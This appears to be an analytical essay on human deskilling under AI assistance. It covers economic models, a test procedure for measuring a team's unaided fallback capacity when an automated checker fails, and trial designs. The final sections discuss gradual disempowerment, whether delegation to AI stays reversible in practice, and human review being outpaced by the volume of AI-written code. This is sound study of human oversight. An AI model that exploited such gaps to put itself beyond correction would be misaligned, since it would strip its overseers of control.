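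The idea that relearning depends on remaining skill is still worth keeping. Suppose each expert can train one newcomer a year. A department with 16 experts can grow to 32 in a year, but one with a single expert needs four years to reach 16. Losing the last few experts would then delay recovery far more than losing the first few. This dependence is more plausible for organisations than for individuals, since the Delft participants relearned their simulator task faster than they had first learned it.

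In Park and colleagues' model, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more capability when K is 0.9. This large relative gain is an increase from only 0.16 to 0.31, so people still lose more than two thirds of full capability. In the simulations, people had to do 40 percent of tasks unaided to raise capability above 0.5, the level the researchers describe as resilient.

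### Choosing to lose skill

In the model by Park and colleagues, people drift into dependence on the AI by comparing themselves with it and copying others. Economists have asked whether someone who foresees the loss of skill might accept it anyway.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who chooses how intensively a worker uses AI and weighs today's productivity against the erosion of skill. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* sets out their formula for output, which is written here with different letters to avoid confusion with the constants above:

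y = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − cu)u

Here u is the share of the task that the worker hands to the tool, and S is the worker's skill. Every worker gets the same benefit a, while the benefit bS increases with skill. The term cu lowers the return as the worker hands over more.

With invented values of a = 0.7, b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, a worker with a skill of 1 produces 1.00 without AI and at most 1.05 with it, by handing over half of the task. Suppose this gradually reduces the worker's skill to 0.8. Using AI remains the best immediate choice throughout the decline, but output eventually falls below its level before AI. At a skill of 0.8, the worker produces the most by handing over three quarters of the task, which yields 0.91, compared with 0.80 without AI.

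A decision-maker who foresees the later loss may still choose the early gain if it counts for more, but the worker may disagree. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains that Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where the worker ends up worse off over a lifetime than without AI. This happens when a firm ignores what the skill is worth to the worker, or when the decision-maker looks less far ahead than the worker does. For example, a manager who expects to leave in two years has little reason to protect a skill that the worker will need for twenty.

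*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) gets a similar result for a whole workforce. AI raises workers' output at every skill level, but total output can still fall because more workers end up at the lower levels. A firm that compared AI users only with equally skilled colleagues would see a benefit even if total output fell.

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) adds the harm that one worker's reliance on AI does to others. AI learns from records of what workers have done, and workers who rely on it too much make those records less useful for everyone. Workers don't take this harm into account, so they use AI more than is good for the economy. In Cai's simulated economy, a highly skilled group exists alongside a group that depends fully on AI. Even a planner who took the harm to others into account would not remove this trap.

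In these models, people can lose skill even when they are neither ignorant nor careless. Whether they do depends on how fast skill erodes and how much AI helps experts compared with novices, so the models alone do not establish that skill is being lost.

### Capability and reliability

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides how far to keep workers engaged in a task the AI does better. Engagement lowers output today, but it can preserve skill for the times when the AI fails. They distinguish improvements in the AI's capability, which make its work better when it functions, from improvements in its reliability, which make it fail less often.

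Workers in this model lose skill when they leave the task to a working AI. They gain it by staying involved, and learn most when the AI sometimes works and sometimes fails. The engagement needed to keep skill constant is:

engagement = erosion rate / (learning rate × failure probability + erosion rate)

Singh and colleagues use an erosion rate of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.5 in their illustrations. At those rates, workers need 63 percent engagement if the AI fails 35 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. But a firm with a more reliable AI has less reason to pay for engagement, because it will seldom need the skill. This result formalizes Bainbridge's argument about reliable systems.

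Future improvements in AI capability make no difference to a firm whose workers cannot leave. A worker's skill is useful to that firm only when the AI fails, however well the AI performs when it works. The firm engages its least skilled workers most, because they earn less and have the most room to improve.

If workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages, a firm can attract them by offering work that builds skill, which will raise their future pay. Skill is worth most to workers who are already close to the AI's level, so firms may engage these workers most and neglect the least skilled. In this case, a more capable AI increases engagement because workers have more to learn from it. Greater reliability can raise or lower engagement. In one numerical example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time, but the peak weakens or disappears if workers learn only from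 watching the AI or only from filling in when it fails.

Mobility can also reduce engagement. A firm that trains people may lose them to a competitor, and this risk outweighs the advantage in recruitment if workers largely ignore how much skill a job builds.

Two of the assumptions need testing before anyone uses these results to decide whom to train. Singh and colleagues assume that workers who are at least as good as the AI never lose skill, but retention experiments suggest that people forget unused skills whether or not a machine could do the task better. They also assume that the workers furthest below the AI learn fastest, whereas Park and colleagues assume that people with almost no skill learn very slowly. A firm following Singh and colleagues could let a worker's skill fall a long way and expect a quick recovery. If Park and colleagues are right, the recovery could take much longer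 than the firm expected.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

In the model by Gan and Gan, capability matters even without mobility, because people contribute while the machine is working. The model adds together the evidence from the staff and the automated checker, and each additional piece of evidence usually helps catch fewer additional errors.

The model's detection formula shows how much a checker can reduce the value of skill. If staff have a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, raising their skill from 2 to 3 in the model's units catches 12 more errors in every hundred when there is no checker. The gain falls to about 7.5 with the weakest checker in the illustration and about 0.1 with the strongest. With the strongest checker, the organisation gains almost nothing from more skilled staff on an ordinary day, so it spends less on maintaining their skill.

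| Checker | Routine practice kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These organisations lose skill even though they foresee the loss and bear the full harm from every error they miss. An organisation that bore only 30 percent of the harm would keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, it would catch 23 percent of errors when the checker first failed, compared with 50 percent for an organisation that bore all the harm.

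Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest checker. But during interruptions, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent. Whether the lower overall rate justifies the higher rate during interruptions depends on what happens during them. Gan and Gan assume that errors are equally frequent whether or not the checker is working. If a software update disabled the checker and also introduced new faults, the strongest checker's overall advantage would be smaller.

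In this illustration, the gap narrows to about six percentage points after ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding skill at once and new training takes effect in the next period.

Improving the checker can increase investment in skill, rather than reduce it, when an organisation tolerates a false-alarm rate below about 2.3 percent and detects fewer than half of the errors. Most faulty cases then produce too little evidence to raise an alarm, and more evidence brings many of them closer to the alarm threshold. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, for example, a modest improvement in a very weak checker can increase the number of additional errors caught with one more unit of skill from about 8.6 to 9.4 in every hundred, which gives the organisation more reason to train its staff. But if the checker can catch at least half of the errors using only basic evidence from untrained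 people, improving it reduces investment in skill even under a strict limit on false alarms.

The result can also fail if the evidence from people and the evidence from the checker do not combine additively. For example, some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, so a better tool makes expertise more valuable.

### Insurers who do not inspect practice

A firm that keeps its people skilled may struggle to prove it to clients. When AI can write a fluent report, clients can no longer tell from the report whether anyone at the firm could have caught its mistakes. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) considers a guarantee under which the firm pays damages if an error gets through. A competent firm expects to pay less often, so it can afford to offer a guarantee that an incompetent firm cannot.

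Insurance can weaken this signal. If an insurer covers part of the damages and charges both firms the same premium, that part of the guarantee costs them the same and cannot tell them apart. In Bauer's model, the range of contract sizes over which one guarantee separates the two firms is proportional to:

firm's own capital + premium factor × audit precision × insurer's capacity

Audit precision is the probability that the insurer finds out how competent the firm is. In Bauer's example, the firm has capital of 1.20, the insurer has capacity of 1.80, and premiums are 25 percent above expected losses. The formula gives 3.45 with a perfect audit and 2.21 with a precision of 45 percent. With no audit, the formula gives 1.20 however much cover the insurer provides.

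More insurance without audits can still shift the guarantee towards larger contracts. When an insurer charges a whole profession one rate, competent firms pay for the mistakes of others. The guarantee then costs every firm more, so it is worthwhile only on larger contracts. Insurance also weakens the incentive to keep staff skilled, because a firm no longer bears the full cost of letting their skills decline. Audits restore part of that incentive, but if the results leak, clients can use them to judge the firm and the guarantee becomes less useful.

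Bauer chose his figures rather than estimating them from insurance data. His audits would examine training logs, drills for unusual cases and staff rosters. Like pilots' landing counts, these records can be a poor guide to ability. An insurer that only counted hours might therefore have low audit precision without realising it, and would learn more by asking a sample of the firm's staff to find known errors without the AI.

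## A protocol for measuring the reserve

An insurer that asks a firm's staff to find known errors without the AI is running a small withdrawal test. Gan and Gan include such tests in a procedure for working out an organisation's reserve, the capacity it must already have when the automation fails so that it can last until help takes effect. Their proposal is the fullest of this kind, but it is untested, and they describe its steps as proposed assessment questions, not a validated checklist.

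This example uses a hypothetical team that reviews changes to an online payment service with the help of an automated checker. The team's test scores come from Gan and Gan's simulated organisation with the intermediate checker. The other inputs are illustrative round numbers, and each period is one month.

### Choosing the error and the cases

The team first names the error it has to catch, such as a change that would let one customer see another's payments, and sets a deadline for catching it, in this case before the change goes live. It also lists the evidence reviewers would still have if the checker failed, such as the service's logs and simple automatic tests. Switching off one checker does not prove that the remaining checks are independent of each other, since a reviewer and a second AI model could both rely on the same faulty document.

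The test needs changes that the staff have not seen before and for which independent experts have settled the correct answers. Serious errors are usually too rare to collect. If one change in 500 had such an error, the team would have to search about 50,000 changes to find 100 examples. The team can instead plant known errors in changes that experts have already verified. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report that many airports measure their baggage screeners this way, using software that adds prerecorded X-ray images of threats to the screeners' normal work.

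Planted errors test only whether people can find errors of that kind. People also tend to flag fewer items when faults are rare. With the same skill, the team might therefore catch a larger share of errors in a test where half the cases are faulty than at work, where one in 500 is.

The cases should also resemble those that reviewers would face in an outage. If the checker fails because the team has started using a programming language it was never validated on, reviewers will have to check unfamiliar code without the tool. A test on familiar code would overstate how well they could cope.

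### Testing with and without the checker

The staff review some cases with the checker and some without it. A hospital study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, shows that such a test is practical. Each radiologist read 258 cases without AI, waited two weeks, and read the same cases in a new order with AI. The workstation timed each reading. Because everyone worked unaided first, memory of the cases could have made the AI look more helpful. The payment team could avoid this by dividing new cases at random into two sets and having half the staff start with the checker.

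A good score with the checker cannot replace the unaided test. In the logic-puzzle trial by Wu and colleagues, predictions based on AI users' aided scores overestimated their later unaided performance by about 6 percent.

The team records the hit rate, which is the share of faulty changes that reviewers flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes that they flag. The hit rate alone is a poor measure because a reviewer who flags every change will flag all the faulty ones.

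The sensitivity index combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(0.50) is 0. Similarly, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.05) is −1.645. The formula assumes that faulty changes look more suspicious to reviewers on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in each group, d′ is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means reviewers cannot tell faulty changes from sound ones.

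Without the checker, the payment team catches 50 percent of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound changes, so its d′ is 0 + 1.645 = 1.645. If the reviewers became more suspicious without becoming more skilled, they might catch 79 percent of the errors and wrongly flag 20 percent of the sound changes, and their d′ would be the same.

### From scores to capacity

Gan and Gan measure capacity in units of d′², because the squares add when sources of evidence are independent. The team can therefore subtract what people would catch without any special training:

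capacity = unaided d′² − d′² of people without the training

| Who is tested | Errors caught at 5% false alarms | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without the training | 13% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Team without the checker | 50% | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Team with the checker | 91% | 2.99 | 8.96 |

The team's capacity is 2.71 − 0.25 = 2.46. If it must catch 90 percent of the errors without the checker, still with 5 percent false alarms, it needs a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926. The required capacity is then 2.926² − 0.25 = 8.31, about 3.4 times what the team has.

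If the reviewers catch only 30 percent of the errors in code written in an unfamiliar programming language, and raise false alarms at the same rate, their capacity for that work is about 1.0. The team should therefore report a separate capacity for each kind of case.

The last two rows of the table help check how well people use the tool. In the model, the team and the checker together should score 2.71 + 6.25 = 8.96. If the team scores only 7 with the checker, the team's evidence may overlap with the checker's, or reviewers may be deferring to the checker when they should trust their own judgement. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and a checker that gives only a pass or fail also loses information. A score above 8.96 would suggest that people and the checker complement each other, and the prediction that better checkers make skill less valuable may then not hold.

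The team can also test the checker alone on recent work to find out whether the checker has become worse without anyone noticing. If a reviewer sees only that the checker has raised no alarm, they cannot tell whether the change is sound or has a fault that the checker no longer detects.

All this assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. The team can check this by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of confidence. If the model is right, a plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) should be a straight line with a slope of 1. With a different slope, d′ would change as reviewers became more or less suspicious, even if their skill stayed the same, so the team would need another index.

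### Why one test cannot show one month's decline

In a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the payment team's d′ has a standard error of about 0.25. The 95 percent confidence interval for the team's capacity is then about 1.1 to 4.3, which is imprecise but still well below 8.31.

The same test would almost certainly miss a month's decline. If 90 percent of the capacity survives each month, the team loses about 0.25 in the first month, and its d′ falls from 1.65 to 1.57. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, more than four times the true change in d′. An 80 percent chance of detecting the decline would require roughly 16,000 faulty and 16,000 sound changes in each test. After a year without practice, the loss would be much larger, and about 210 of each would be enough.

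Gan and Gan note that most of the uncertainty comes from the sound changes. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, only about five of the 100 would trigger an alarm. Using 400 sound changes would cut the standard error of d′ to 0.16. Sound changes are usually easier to find than faulty ones, so adding more of them may be the easiest way to make the estimate more precise.

*The sampling distribution of d'* (Miller, 1996) calculates the exact distribution of d′ and shows other problems with small tests. d′ is undefined when a reviewer flags all or none of the faulty changes, or all or none of the sound ones. A reviewer with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag none of 20 sound changes 36 percent of the time. Testers often replace a count of zero with 0.5, but this limits the highest possible score. With eight faulty and eight sound changes, a perfect reviewer gets a d′ of only 3.1.

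Changing the size of the test can also create a false trend. Miller simulated experiments in which everyone had the same skill, but some people judged 20 cases of each kind and others judged 80. The group with fewer cases scored significantly higher in 8.8 percent of the experiments, compared with the 2.5 percent expected by chance. An organisation that enlarged its test from one year to the next might therefore see a decline in skill that had not happened. Miller recommends at least 50 to 100 cases of each kind when d′ is below 3, and more for higher values.

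### Estimating the survival rate and lead time

The survival rate, q, links the team's capacity in one period to its capacity in the next:

next capacity = q × present capacity + capacity added by practice and training

If people get almost no practice between two tests, the team can estimate q directly. A fall from 2.46 to 1.31 over six months leaves 53 percent of the capacity, so q is the sixth root of 0.53, or about 0.90 per month. In ordinary work people do get some practice, so the team would record it and use regression to separate its effect from q. The records have to show who diagnosed errors unaided and how often, so attendance lists aren't enough.

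Errors in the test scores make q look too low. Suppose the team compares many reviewers whose true capacities have a standard deviation of 0.8, using a test with 100 cases of each kind and a standard error of 0.8. Half of the variance in the scores would then be due to chance. If the true value of q were 0.9, a simple regression would estimate it at about 0.45, and the team would greatly overestimate the reserve it needed.

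To remove this bias, Gan and Gan propose scoring two halves of each test separately. Luck in one half does not carry over to the other, so what the scores share reflects real differences in skill. The regression can then use the second score as an instrument for the first, keeping only the part of the first that the second predicts.

The team also can't take q straight from a retention experiment that reports the loss of d′ or another raw score, because a 10 percent fall in d′ is a 19 percent fall in d′². A constant q is an assumption too. Skill may fall quickly at first and then more slowly, as in the power-law curve discussed earlier, so the team should test people after gaps similar to the outages it is planning for.

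The lead time, L, is the number of periods before new training or outside help takes effect. It can be estimated from training records, which show how long past trainees took to become competent. Gan and Gan regard this estimate as cautious, because trainees can begin to contribute before they are fully competent. But it could be too short if an outage leaves experienced reviewers little time to teach. A rehearsal should therefore include the training itself, or at least the hours experts would have left for it.

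### Calculating the reserve

Suppose q is 0.9 and L is 4. The checker fails at the start of the first month, and training that begins then first contributes in the fifth. The existing staff have to meet the target for four months, during which they lose capacity three times. If they start with a capacity of K, they will have 0.9³ × K, or 0.729K, in the fourth month. This has to be at least 8.31:

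reserve = required capacity / q^(L − 1) = 8.31 / 0.9³ ≈ 11.4

A team with a capacity of exactly 8.31 would catch 90 percent of the errors in the first month but about 81 percent in the fourth. A team with the full reserve would start at about 96 percent and fall to 90 percent. The payment team, with its capacity of 2.46, would fall from 50 percent to about 41 percent.

To keep a reserve of 11.4 at a survival rate of 0.9, the team also has to replace about 1.14 units of capacity every month. That is more than four times what it needs to replace now.

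The calculation includes no gain in skill from checking by hand during the outage until the fifth month. This seems pessimistic, because the staff would be practising the task they need to perform. The required reserve would be smaller if that practice took effect sooner, if the outage ended early, or if some training were already under way. For example, if a class already in training adds 2 units in the third month, the second month becomes the hardest to cover, and the team needs a starting capacity of only 8.31 / 0.9, or about 9.2.

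The 90 percent target has to be chosen on safety grounds, because the formula does not determine it. An organisation that only minimises its expected costs may choose a smaller reserve, because it gives little weight to rare failures. An organisation can seldom tell from its own history how often the checker will fail, and a fixed minimum avoids the need to estimate this. In Gan and Gan's simulations, requiring at least 50 percent detection raised costs by about 15 percent for the organisation with the strongest checker and did not raise them for organisations with the two weaker checkers.

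### Finding the cause with a staggered rollout

Repeated tests of only the payment team couldn't show that the checker had caused a loss of capacity. To test for that, researchers could use the staggered rollout that Gan and Gan propose, in which many teams adopt the checker in a random order. The researchers would test how well every team works without the checker, both before the first team adopts it and at each later step of the rollout.

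Hussey and Hughes (2007), in *Design and analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, describe a trial of this kind in public health. Twenty-four county health districts in Washington state were to adopt a new way of treating the partners of people with sexually transmitted infections, six districts at a time, at six-month intervals. Researchers would measure infections in every district at the start and in each later interval, five rounds in all.

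With 24 software teams, the researchers could compare the six that adopted the checker first with those still waiting for it. They would also have to allow for changes over time, because as more teams adopt the checker, anything else that changes during the trial will tend to coincide with its use. If the code gets harder every month, for example, a simple comparison of scores with and without the checker will make its effect look worse than it is. Hussey and Hughes show that leaving time out of the analysis generally biases the result.

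Their standard analysis also assumes that an intervention takes full effect at once and that the effect then stays constant, which isn't true of skill decay. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, found that when an effect changes with time since adoption, the standard analysis can give some of the later effects a negative weight.

The payment example shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose that all 24 teams start with a capacity of 2.46 on average, that teams lose 10 percent of it each month after adopting the checker, and that lasting differences between teams account for half of the variance in their monthly scores. Kenny and colleagues' formula then gives these weights:

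| Months with the checker | True loss of capacity | Weight in the standard analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.15 |

The average loss over the four months is 0.56, but the standard analysis would estimate it at about 0.20. If teams lost nothing in the first two months, 0.2 in the third and 0.4 in the fourth, the same analysis would estimate a small gain. The researchers could avoid this by estimating the effect separately for each length of exposure. *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the average effect over a period from the effect at one point in time. For a reserve, the effect after the longest exposure is probably more useful than the average.

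The longest exposure is the hardest to study because every team has the tool by the last round, leaving none for comparison. In the fourth round, six teams have used it for three months and six have not yet received it. If every team judges 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the true difference of 0.67 between these groups has a standard error of about 0.47 from test error alone. The comparison would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the loss, even though each round would use 4,800 test cases. An analysis that used every round would have a better chance, but the trial would still need more teams, cases or time.

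Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design that withdraws the aid in stages as well as introducing it in stages. Some people always have the aid, some never do, some start using it at randomly chosen times, and others begin with it and lose it at randomly chosen times. The researchers can then estimate what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect:

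skilling effect = average result just after losing the aid − average result of people who never had it

Some people in this design never receive the aid, so it keeps a comparison group to the end, unlike the staggered rollout. It also avoids a weakness of the ACCEPT colonoscopy trial and of trials that decide case by case whether to provide the aid. In those trials, the unaided decisions come from people who have also been using the aid.

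Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative skilling effect as a sign of deskilling. It could also appear if everyone improved but those with the aid improved less, as Wu and colleagues' puzzle solvers appeared to do. A baseline test would help distinguish the two. The comparison also uses people's first decision without the aid, so it includes any brief difficulty in readjusting. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which may be unrealistic for AI tools that developers update often.

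Gan and Gan would also randomise a training programme, because even a clear decline would not show that reduced practice was the cause. The researchers would have to measure what people learned from the programme, since equal hours of training do not guarantee equal learning.

### Time, preparation and turnover

The index d′ describes how well people judge a case, not how quickly. Suppose 60 changes arrive each day and the payment team can review only 45 without the checker. If the team catches 90 percent of the errors in those 45 and lets the other 15 go live unchecked, it catches only about 68 percent of all errors. The team therefore needs to record how long each review takes and test itself with a realistic number of cases.

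Advance notice can also inflate the results. Staff who know the date of a test can study for it, and a manager may put the best reviewers on duty. The team could choose reviewers and dates at random. It could also score the first few cases separately, so that quick improvement during the test does not hide lost skill. Staff should know that tests take place, even if they do not know when.

The team should also record each test as practice. Otherwise, it may credit the extra skill to a high survival rate.

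Gan and Gan treat departures as a reduction in the survival rate and experienced hires as an addition to capacity. Suppose remaining reviewers keep 90 percent of their capacity each month, while 5 percent leave and untrained newcomers replace them. If the leavers have average skill, q falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the reserve rises from 11.4 to 13.3. An organisation that retested only the people who stayed would miss this loss. If nobody replaces the leavers, the average d′ may not change, but the team will review fewer cases.

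Once an organisation has set its detection target, it could borrow the structure of the rules for reactor operators, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic test, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the detection target instead of on hours.

### Alternatives to a larger reserve

The payment team's reserve is far below 11.4, and training may not be the best way to close the gap. The table shows how other changes would affect the reserve, with the target held at 90 percent and the survival rate at 0.9.

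| Plan for an outage | Required capacity | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, help after four months | 8.31 | 11.4 |
| Same, but help after two months | 8.31 | 9.2 |
| 20% false alarms, help after four months | 4.26 | 5.8 |
| 5% false alarms, second checker as good as the first | 2.06 | 2.8 |

Accepting more false alarms halves the reserve, but the team then has to re-examine or postpone one in five sound changes. If the team is already short of time, some of the benefit will disappear.

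Adding a second checker reduces the required reserve most in this example. The team's present capacity of 2.46 would meet the target for the first two months and fall just short in the third. But the calculation assumes that the second checker keeps working when the first fails and provides independent evidence. Two products that use the same AI model might fail on the same day or miss the same errors.

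If the team can safely stop making changes until the checker returns, it may need no reserve. It would have to consider urgent security repairs, because postponing them could leave customers exposed for longer. The team could freeze all other changes and keep a smaller group of reviewers trained for those repairs, with their own test cases and target.

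## From single tasks to a warning sign of lost control

The payment team's test covers one task in one company. A society hands thousands of tasks to AI, and its people might stay able to do most of them but lose the ability to do the few most important ones.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their society even if no AI system ever tries to seize it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems need human work and thought to run. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. Companies need workers, and governments need the taxes those workers pay, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably well off. Those reasons weaken if AI does the work better and more cheaply.

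This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that keep strict human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. Employers and students have less reason to invest in skills they expect machines to take over, so human ability can decline before machines can do the work. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, a state that taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income protects their living standards, but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer relies on their work. Kulveit and colleagues think such pressures could reinforce one another until the loss of human influence is permanent.

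*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, correctly points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But measuring what people can still do requires no forecast of that progress. If it stalls, the measurements may stay level.

To detect disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. They would also track how much widely consumed content people still create, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They acknowledge that many of these economic, cultural and political systems lack an outside reference point for judging how well they serve people. They also ask how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Most of their metrics can't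 show this difference because they measure how much AI does.

### High delegation can be reversible

Suppose AI reads 90 percent of the scans at two hospitals. At one, the radiologists regularly pass unaided tests, and enough of them are on duty to read the urgent scans if the system fails. At the other, the radiologists can no longer read those scans reliably. AI's share of the work is the same at both, but only the first hospital could take the work back.

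Some measures of dependence miss this difference. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a dependency ratio:

dependency ratio = AI's performance alone / performance of people and AI together

It classes values from 0.8 to 1 as dominated by AI. The payment team catches 50 percent of errors without its checker. The checker catches 80 percent alone, and together they catch 91 percent, so the ratio of the checker's rate to the combined rate is 0.88. In Gan and Gan's model, a team that catches 90 percent unaided would catch about 99 percent with the same checker, for a ratio of 0.81. Both teams fall in the AI-dominated class, although only the second could meet the target without the checker.

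Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system, yet find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They ask whether delegation remains "reversible in practice". In their account, the ability to intervene also depends on whether people can find the process causing harm, see what it does and isolate the system, whether someone has effective authority, and how heavily important services rely on the system. They give no formula for combining these factors with independent fallback capacity.

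Delegation becomes disempowerment in their sense only if people permanently lose meaningful influence and any realistic way of restoring it. A measure of fallback capacity helps assess whether people could restore their influence. It reveals less about the everyday influence that concerns Kulveit and colleagues, which people have because they are needed. For example, a country could use simulators to keep its power engineers in perfect practice while no power company needed their work. The engineers could take over in a crisis, but a strike would have no effect.

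### A ratio for each critical function

A candidate indicator would start with a list of functions that have to continue if AI becomes unavailable, or if people decide to stop using it. For each one, an assessor would specify a minimum service and estimate this ratio:

ratio = capacity available without AI / capacity required

Fallback capacity can be measured in hours of qualified work. Required capacity is the number of hours needed each day to maintain the minimum service. Available capacity counts only the hours of people who have passed a withdrawal test and could be on duty in time. The figures below are invented.

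| Function | Hours required a day | Hours available a day | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency dispatch | 2,000 | 2,800 | 1.40 |
| Electricity control | 500 | 650 | 1.30 |
| Urgent hospital scans | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.20 |
| Water treatment | 600 | 660 | 1.10 |
| Urgent repairs to payment software | 400 | 120 | 0.30 |

Emergency dispatchers cannot repair payment software, so their spare hours cannot cover a failure there. The average ratio of 1.06 and the ratio of total hours, 1.21, both look safe because they let spare hours in one function offset a shortage in another. Capping every ratio at 1 before averaging would lower the average to 0.86 and show that there is a gap. Only the separate ratios show where it is, so the indicator should report the weakest functions alongside any average.

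A failure in one function can also disable others that look safe. Communications depend on electricity, for example, and supplies of food and medicines depend on logistics. If payments stop for long enough, a water company with plenty of skilled staff may be unable to buy chemicals.

Counting functions separately can hide shared staff. Suppose the same 200 hours of engineers' time are listed for both electricity and water. If one AI provider serves both functions and fails, and the engineers go to the power company, the ratio for water drops from 1.10 to 0.77.

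The lowest reading in a long list usually exaggerates the problem, because it partly reflects bad luck in testing. If 50 functions all had a true ratio of 1.2 and the measurements had a standard error of 0.15, the lowest reading would be about 0.86 on average. An assessor should retest the weakest functions before anyone spends money on them.

A useful warning also has to arrive before the ratio reaches 1. If the ratio is falling by 15 percent a year and new experts take four years to train, training has to begin while the ratio is still about 1.9 (1 / 0.85⁴). At that rate of decline, it would already be too late to start training for every function in the table. A single test can't measure the rate, so the tests have to be repeated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar case for military AI, where people may not notice they are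 losing control until they have already ceded their authority. It suggests that repeated measurements might detect the loss earlier.

### Falling behind without losing skill

The ratio can fall even if nobody forgets anything. For a team that reviews AI-written software, it can be broken down as follows:

ratio = (reviewers × hours each) / (changes × hours per change)

Suppose 40 reviewers each have six hours a day and can review a change to the required standard in two hours. At first the AI writes 100 changes a day.

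| Situation | Hours available | Hours required | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 240 | 200 | 1.20 |
| AI writes 150 changes a day | 240 | 300 | 0.80 |
| Changes become harder and take three hours each | 240 | 300 | 0.80 |
| More changes, and harder ones | 240 | 450 | 0.53 |
| Reviewers lose skill and need 2.5 hours per change | 240 | 250 | 0.96 |

Refresher training would help in the last case, but in the others the organisation needs more reviewers, fewer changes or simpler software. Speed can be a harder limit than volume. If someone has to find a fault within an hour and a review takes two hours, hiring more reviewers helps only if they can split the review.

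Some evidence suggests that this is already happening. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They also found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer comments and automatic checks may catch some faults. But a reviewer can't check more code equally closely without spending more time or working faster.

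Supervising AI and replacing it require different amounts of work. Checking everything a running system produces takes more work as its output grows. If the system stops, it makes no new changes, and the staff may only have to make urgent repairs, though they would still have to understand whatever the AI had written by then. An assessor should therefore report separate ratios for supervision and replacement.

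### What existing data offer

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for several patterns, including the user's reliance and dependency. Two of the study's four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

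| Reliance | What the rating describes | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Habitual checking, or discomfort without AI | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | Difficulty functioning without AI, and distress when it is unavailable | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | Unable to function without AI | 1 in 2,500 |

Together, these make up less than 1 percent of conversations. This is mildly reassuring about emotional and practical dependence, but we can infer very little from it about fallback capacity, because the ratings are based on what users write and nobody tested what they could do without Claude. The researchers also screened out purely technical conversations at the start. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but never mentions it would count as having no reliance.

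The ratings are rough. More than 95 percent were within one level of a human rater's judgement, but the scale has only four levels, including "none". A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study also looked at each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so it could not show whether anyone was becoming more dependent.

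Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of potential disempowerment, such as users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions, became more common. So did reliance and the other factors that might amplify disempowerment. The researchers could not identify the cause. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and the kind of people who do so may have changed.

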